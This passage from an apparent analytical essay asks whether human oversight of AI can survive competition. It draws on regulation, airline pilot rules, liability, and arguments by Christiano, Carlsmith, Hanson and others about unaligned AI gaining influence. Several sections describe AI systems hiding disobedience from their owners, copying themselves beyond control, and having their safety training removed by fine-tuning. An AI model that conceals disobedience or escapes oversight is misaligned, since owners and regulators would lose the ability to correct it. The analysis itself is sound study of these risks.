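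The strictest state laws each cover a single profession. Since August 2025, Illinois has required a licensed therapist to review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. California requires a doctor or another licensed professional to decide whether a health insurer can refuse care as medically unnecessary.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the auditors will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", so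 a company with weak controls that work as designed might pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method. Because the main American developers all signed, an audit shouldn't put any of them far behind the others, but nobody can fine a company that skips it.

A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The talks could eventually lead to limits that both countries accept, but they don't oblige either country to keep people in control.

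| Rule | Does it require people to oversee the AI's decisions? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, but rarely to approve each one | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California law on frontier developers | No | In force since January 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | No, but firms with real human review avoid other duties | Duties start in January 2027 |
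| Illinois employment law | No | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois therapy law | Yes, a therapist must approve AI-drafted treatment plans | In force since August 2025 |
| White House accord | No, people check the developer's controls | Voluntary |
| US–China dialogue | No | Talks |

### Why airliners still have two pilots

American airlines that fly large passenger jets must put at least two pilots in the cockpit, however automated the aircraft is. Suppose a co-pilot costs $200 an hour, a two-hour flight carries 150 passengers, and each pays $150. The co-pilot then costs $2.67 per passenger, or 1.8% of the fare. If only one airline flew without co-pilots, and its profit margin was 3%, its profit would rise by about 60%.

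Competition hasn't led airlines to drop the second pilot because the rules forbid it. Every competitor pays for one, so fares cover the cost and no airline falls behind. The rule is also easy to enforce, since staff and inspectors would probably notice a jet with only one pilot before its first departure. It would be much harder to notice that a human reviewer was approving an AI's work without reading it.

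The flight engineer, who monitored the engines and other systems, had no such lasting protection. Aircraft such as the Boeing 767 automated most of the job, and in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly them safely. Airlines then gradually dropped the flight engineer. Only Ansett, an Australian airline under pressure from its unions, bought 767s with a place for one. It could afford to because government policy let just two airlines compete on Australia's main routes until 1990.

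A rule can therefore preserve a costly human role for decades, but perhaps only while regulators believe the person makes the system safer. They still believe this about the second pilot. In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that there was not enough evidence that a jet is as safe when one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. If AI becomes so reliable that human reviewers mostly add mistakes, as they already do in some tasks, regulators will find it harder to defend a rule requiring human review.

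### Will courts, insurers and customers pay for oversight?

Courts can make AI without human oversight less profitable by holding its owners liable for the damage it does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the airline had to pay only about C$800, far too little to justify having a person check every answer.

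Larger accidents create a different problem, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose an unreviewed system has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage, and human review cuts that to 0.2%. Review then prevents an average of $800,000 of damage a year. But if the company has only $5 million, review saves its owners an average of only $40,000 a year. They would drop any review that costs more than that, even if it would save other people far more than it costs.

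Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers charged $800,000 more to cover the unreviewed system, though no insurance could compensate anyone for human extinction. Some insurers would rather not cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard clauses from Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording. Such an exclusion gives a large company more reason to be careful, because it bears its own losses, but changes little for a firm that would go bankrupt.

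Customers might also pay for human oversight. In a 2017 survey by the bank UBS, 54% of people said they were unlikely to board a plane without pilots, and only 17% said they were likely to. Passengers may not act as they tell a survey they would. Obi, a company that compares taxi fares, found in 2025 that Waymo's driverless rides in San Francisco cost about $20 on average, against less than $16 for Uber. Waymo was still winning customers, some of whom were paying about 30% more for a ride without a driver. Customers who want a safe or pleasant service therefore won't necessarily pay for a human to control it.

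Customers also need to know which firms really have oversight. If half of the firms that advertise human review don't provide it, a customer who would pay $2.66 for real review should offer only $1.33 for an unverified claim of review. An honest firm would then recover only half of its disadvantage, unless an independent inspector could confirm that its reviewers do their work.

### Breeders or natural selection?

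In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich think customers, regulators and courts can steer the selection of AI systems. They accept Hendrycks' claim that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders often kill dogs that attack people, or stop those dogs from reproducing, so dogs as a whole have become gentler. They argue that selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, but when people choose which individuals reproduce, the result depends on what those people want.

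AI is still domesticated in this sense. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; it didn't emerge from GPT-4 competing in the wild. Developers also copy ideas from each other and redesign systems from scratch, so AI doesn't evolve through small inherited changes in separate lineages, as most animals do. Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people have bred vicious fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI.

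Hendrycks would likely answer that competition determines what the breeders select. He has argued that people who select AI systems mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices have the same effect as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also reward safety. Passengers want to arrive safely, and airlines have become much safer while competing fiercely. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

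Their other example, nuclear power, partly supports Hendrycks. Reactors became very safe, but Boudry (2025), in a popular summary of the article, blames excessive rules for making them slow and expensive to build. Coal and gas plants didn't have those costs. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17.5% in 1996 to 9% in 2024, which corresponds to a growth gap of about 2.7% a year. Cheap gas, falling prices for solar and wind power and the public's fear of radiation also contributed. Still, safety rules can make an industry lose market share if its rivals don't have to follow them.

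The two sides disagree partly about how well breeders can see what they are selecting. Suppose disobedient AI systems spread 5% a year faster because they make more money, and owners find and scrap 10% of them each year. By the enforcement condition, disobedience dies out. If the systems hide their disobedience and owners find only 2%, it spreads. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, and selfishness is what the argument is meant to explain. They also know of no convincing reason why such deception would build up over many generations without developers noticing. But a small amount of disobedience could arise by accident in training, and selection would then only need to preserve it.

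They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because people use it for so many purposes and understand little of what happens inside it. Breeders have coped with similar ignorance, though not always safely. New potato varieties have sometimes turned out to be poisonous.

Boudry adds that even hostile states want AI that obeys them. This is a good reason to expect a low or negative alignment tax in many settings, since buyers gain little from AI that ignores their instructions. It is a much weaker reason to expect people to keep reviewing AI's decisions, because buyers may want an obedient system that no longer waits for approval.

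### Foreign rivals and open models

A government can enforce oversight rules only on firms within its jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in Europe or whose systems' output is used there, so they can't undercut European companies in that market by skipping the oversight it requires. Such a rule is harder to apply to ordinary imports, because a customs officer can't tell from a shirt whether a person approved the factory's decisions.

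Foreign companies may also leave. The earlier firm's profit on $100 of sales fell from $20 to $16 when oversight added 5% to its costs. If it can't run separate versions of its business for different countries, it earns more by leaving the regulated market and dropping oversight only if that market provides less than a fifth of its sales. If oversight adds 20% to its costs, the firm leaves unless the market provides at least four-fifths of its sales. A large market can therefore spread a cheap rule well beyond its borders, but an expensive rule mostly drives firms away. Between rival armies, *d* is zero unless they agree on a treaty and a way to verify it.

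Anybody can download an open model, so its developer can't recall it, and users can remove its safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) largely undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Because that model was closed, OpenAI could at least screen what customers trained it on, but nobody can do this for a copy on a private computer. The best open models still trail the leading closed ones, so a firm that uses one to escape a rule gives up some performance.

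This undermines rules about alignment more than rules about human oversight. A law requiring a person to approve each loan applies to a bank whichever model it runs, and inspectors can visit the bank. But if an AI system with no owner copied itself between computers, inspectors would have nobody to visit. Boudry and Friederich compare such a system to an animal that has gone feral, and agree with Hendrycks that natural selection among superintelligent systems of this kind could be very dangerous.

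## How much influence would people keep if the penalty lasted?

If neither rules nor customers cancel the penalty, overseen actors lose ground, but they may not lose everything. People who kept nine-tenths of the world's resources could still run their own affairs. People who kept a hundredth might be rich or helpless. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be worth ten times as much as the whole economy today, but people would have it only as long as whoever controlled the other 99% let them. (Calculations that name no source are own arithmetic.)

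### Why half is a dangerous place to be

In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor studied how much a group can be sure of keeping when players divide a prize of fixed size under rules that treat every player alike.

In one of her games, each player names a number, say from 1 to 100, and those who named the most popular number share the prize. If 51 of 100 players form a group, they can pick a number at random and all name it. The other players have one chance in 100 of guessing it, so the group expects more than 99% of the prize. A minority therefore can't count on keeping anything, even under fair rules. If AI systems that didn't serve people held most of the power and acted together, people's share would depend on those systems' goals.

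A large majority is much safer. Suppose one of 100 equal players is an unaligned AI, and each of the other 99 independently uses the AI's strategy. Because the rules treat all the players alike, each expects 1% of the prize, including the AI. More generally, for any whole number *k* above 1, a group with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize. The theorem's guarantee rises in steps, so a group with 65% of the players, just short of two-thirds, is guaranteed only half the prize. A commenter found games in which such a group can't get more than that.

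Taylor points out that copying an AI's strategy is harder in the real world, where the best move depends on where a player is and what it has. People would need to copy how the AI turns its circumstances into a plan, and she says it isn't obvious how to do that.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano built on this argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy that gains them about as much "flexible" influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory and doesn't require spying on a rival. People's AI would search for good plans in the same way as the unaligned AI, but people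 would keep the gains.

In Christiano's main example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. If the assumption holds, the growth gap is zero, and people can expect to keep 99% however long the competition lasts. Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to start from, though not strictly true. He adds that a large majority needn't rely on copying, because it can stop a minority from doing something harmful.

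The example assumes that people can already build aligned AI. In a comment, Rohin Shah doubted that the world would reach that position. He worried mostly that people would deploy AI without solving alignment, in which case he would expect unaligned AI to control most of the resources.

### A loss that happens once

People also care about things other than the distant future. Suppose the unaligned AI spends its whole 1% on gaining long-run influence, while people spend only a tenth of their 99%. The AI would then have 1 part in 10.9, or about 9%, of the long-run influence, and people would have the other 91%. Christiano rounds the AI's share to 10% and describes it as a one-time advantage. The AI would draw level only if people's spending on the future fell to about 1% of their resources.

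The outcome depends heavily on the starting share. If unaligned AI began with 10% of resources and people again spent a tenth of theirs, the AI would end up with 53% and people would lose their majority. In the first case, the same rate of spending lowers people's share by 8 percentage points.

The loss happens only once if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and reinvest everything it earns. If they instead save a tenth of their income each year, the loss compounds. With a 5% return on capital, the AI's wealth would grow by 5% a year and people's by 0.5%, so the AI's share of all wealth would rise from 1% to half in about a century. Christiano suggests that the majority could take back some of this advantage by taxing savers. Removing it entirely in this example would require a 90% tax on the AI's returns.

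Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, objected that even a one-time loss could be serious. People might decide after more thought that they should have cared far more about the long run, and by then they would have lost much of what the universe could offer.

### Which failures compound?

Christiano lists eleven ways in which his assumption could fail. He doesn't sort them into level costs and growth costs, so the last column here is own classification:

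| Failure | What people can't easily copy | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | The full ability of advanced AI, if people can't make it serve them | Compounds if the unaligned AI keeps planning better |
| Change between generations | Goals that stay fixed while each human generation changes its own | Could compound |
| Institutions with their own aims | Organisations that pursue whatever is easiest to measure | Could compound |
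| Human fragility | A threat to release a plague or ruin ecosystems | Level cost of protection, or everything at once |
| Manipulation of the AI's owners | Freedom from owners whose minds a rival can change | Level cost of isolation, or growth cost if it reduces trade |
| Uneven persuasion | Simple ideas that win people over more easily | Compounds if converts recruit others |
| Threats in bargaining | Willingness to destroy the world | Once, but possibly half of everything |
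| Recklessness | Profitable gambles that risk extinction | Compounds until a gamble fails |
| Unity | Simple goals that make it easy to form coalitions | Level cost, or growth cost if the coalition reinvests its gains |
| Simulations | Unclear | Unclear |
| Other preferences | Spending everything on the future, without scruples | Level cost for a fund set aside once, growth cost if scruples slow growth every year |

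Christiano considers alignment the most important item. He worries much less about change between generations, partly because he thinks future generations may be wiser. He has no firm view about threats. In his example, 1% of agents might threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split, a tactic the other 99% could not copy. If the threat worked, people's share would fall from 99% to half in a single bargain. A growth gap of 1% a year would take 460 years to produce the same loss.

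Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the post, traced most of the list to three causes. Some goals are easier to pursue than others, for instance because people can easily check whether an AI has achieved them. Taylor's theorem assumes a prize of fixed size, but real rivals can destroy part of it. People also want things besides influence, such as staying alive and talking to each other without being manipulated.

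### Does an obedient AI inherit its owner's mistakes?

Dai's main objection is that an aligned AI that defers to its owner's judgement may also respect the owner's mistakes, which a rival AI with no owner can exploit. He compares the owner to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player can see the opponent getting better positions but can't do anything about it except hand every decision to an AI that cares only about winning.

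Christiano replied that the owner wouldn't choose the strategy. An instruction such as "start a car company" would limit the AI to its owner's ideas about business, but the owner could instead ask it to make money and keep the owner in control of it. If the owner believed that other AI systems were collecting more useful resources, the AI would do better by the owner's own standards if it collected those too. Christiano uses "what people want" to mean roughly what they would want after careful thought.

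Dai objected that people might know in general that rivals were gathering more useful resources, but have no way to match them and still correct their own AI. The exchange ended without agreement. Christiano conceded another danger, that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Christiano's reply reduces the competitive penalty by redefining human control. An owner who only sets the AI's aim and can later change it adds almost no delay. But if they can't follow the AI's steps, they depend entirely on its alignment, so the reply works only if people have solved the first problem on his list.

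### Rivals that want nothing but growth

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 talk that some rivals could have an advantage even over people with perfectly aligned AI. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips wouldn't have this advantage, because it gathers resources to use later, and people can do the same until it starts making paperclips. The two sides also have a reason to make a deal if competing wastes resources that both could use.

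Carlsmith worries more about agents that value only expansion, which he compares to locusts and also calls power maximisers. Such an agent would gladly burn everything in one galaxy to reach the next 1% faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else would have to destroy it too or fall behind. Agreement can't solve this, because an agent that doesn't regard burning galaxies as a waste gains nothing from a treaty to prevent it.

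Good agents may also be unwilling to copy advantages besides lying and stealing. A rival may exploit others, or may not consider whether its strategy causes suffering. It may also save money by not checking whether its successors share its values. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know how large any of these advantages would be, and says the answer for space depends on physics he isn't an expert in.

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models how such competition could shape a civilisation spreading between stars. Its colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody can enforce property rights ahead of the frontier, so whoever arrives first keeps the oasis. The colonists differ in what they value, and the process lasts long enough for selection to act on them.

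If colonies at the frontier could regularly increase in number, some could trade some of that growth for speed and pull ahead. The frontier would therefore speed up until each colony produced, on average, only one successful successor. The other seeds a colony sends out die on the way or fail to find a free place to land. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The colonists at the front end up valuing mainly what keeps them there, regardless of what their ancestors wanted.

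Such selection needs many generations. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, while colonists who travel very far on each trip would go through few generations. Suppose a growth-only strategy gains 10% on its rivals in each generation. Starting from a 1% share, it needs about 48 generations to reach half. If the whole expansion takes ten generations, the strategy's share reaches 2.6%.

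### Can good values travel as fast?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, argued that pursuing other values would barely slow an expanding civilisation. It could expand about as fast as its rival until it reached the last accessible galaxies, and only then use resources to create happy lives. Until then, its probes would only need to carry some extra instructions, which he guessed might slow them by one part in a trillion. After the rival had travelled ten billion light-years, the civilisation would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, far less than the differences that chance would produce.

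Shulman also pointed out that the race has an end. The universe is expanding, so travellers can reach only galaxies within some billions of light-years. Without that limit, even the smallest difference in speed would eventually decide the outcome.

We can estimate how small the difference would have to be. Suppose two civilisations start ten light-years apart at the same time and spread at nearly the speed of light. The first to arrive keeps each place, and both can reach everything within ten billion light-years. If we ignore the expansion of space during the journey, the faster civilisation encloses the slower one in a sphere whose radius is about ten light-years divided by twice the speed penalty:

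| Speed penalty | Share that the slower civilisation gets | Head start that would keep it level to the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Practically nothing | 100 million years |
| One part in a million | Practically nothing | 10,000 years |
| One part in two billion | 31% | 5 years |
| One part in a trillion | Just under 50% | 4 days |

Carlsmith's imagined 1% gain would therefore be decisive if the rival could sustain it for the whole journey, while Shulman's penalty would hardly matter. The difference between them depends partly on how often the travellers stop. If a careful civilisation stopped every ten light-years and spent a month checking that its next probes still shared its values, it would lose about 0.8% of its average speed. If it made only ten stops in all, it would lose less than a year over the whole journey. Shulman expected computers to keep such values intact using few resources,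 by comparing several copies and correcting errors.

In a comment on Shulman's argument, Hanson accepted that patient colonists could keep a large share if they controlled much of the frontier at the start and competed as hard as everyone else. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding a patient person.

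### The danger of stopping such a rival

If people can't match agents that want only growth or make a deal with them, they may have to prevent anyone from creating them. Carlsmith considers bans on building such agents, and limits on settling space, reproduction, military power and technological progress. He finds these measures frightening because a government able to enforce them could become tyrannical, or suppress new ideas along with dangerous rivals. He still thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of such control, at least over growth-only agents.

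The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He feared that, even without a war or sudden disaster, competition could favour beings that give up leisure, art, friendship and perhaps consciousness. He thought only a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level, could reliably prevent this. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson likewise argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

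Carlsmith also questions how bad a world of growth-only agents would be. The agents would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and perhaps any mind like that is conscious. He still thinks the chance of a terrible outcome is too high for anyone to simply let the competition run.

### Owning the AI without doing the work

On Earth, people could stop reviewing AI's work and just own the companies that use it. Nobody would have to approve anything, so the human-oversight cost and the autonomy premium would both disappear. If the alignment tax were also close to zero, a company with human owners could produce as much as one without them.

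It would still differ in one respect, because people take money out of the companies they own. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, people own 99% of it, and they always spend half of what it earns. A rival that reinvests everything would grow by 20% a year and people's capital by 10%, so the rival would go from 1% of all capital to half in about 53 years. But if people spent half of the first year's profit and the same amount every year after that, they would eventually have about half the wealth they would have had by spending nothing. Their share would fall from 99% to 98% and stay there. A comfortable standard of living is therefore a level cost, unless it always rises in line with profits, which makes it a growth cost.

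A company with no human owners can exist only if the law allows it or nobody enforces the law. Governments could require every company to have a human beneficiary, or tax profits that never reach one. Whether people keep their influence would then depend on who makes these rules and who can enforce them.

How much influence people would keep also depends on who owns the AI. Christiano's 99% is humanity's combined share. If 1% of people owned nine-tenths of that share, they would each have, on average, 891 times as much as everyone else. Most people would then control very little, even though humanity as a whole still controlled nearly everything. Sharing the income needn't require a large tax. If AI did all the work and American output grew tenfold, a tax of 6% of output would raise as much as workers receive now, which is about 60% of today's output.

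Without jobs, though, people couldn't strike to obtain such a tax or defend it. They would still have votes and property rights, but these protect them only if courts, police and soldiers enforce the law. Christiano notes that a company with 10,000 employees may be much smarter than any one person, yet it mostly uses its influence to pay wages and dividends. So owners can benefit from an organisation they couldn't run themselves. But people staff today's companies and courts, and they can refuse an order to cheat the shareholders or ignore an election. If AI does those jobs too, ownership protects people only if the AI that enforces the law also obeys it, even when a government or a few wealthy owners order it not to.
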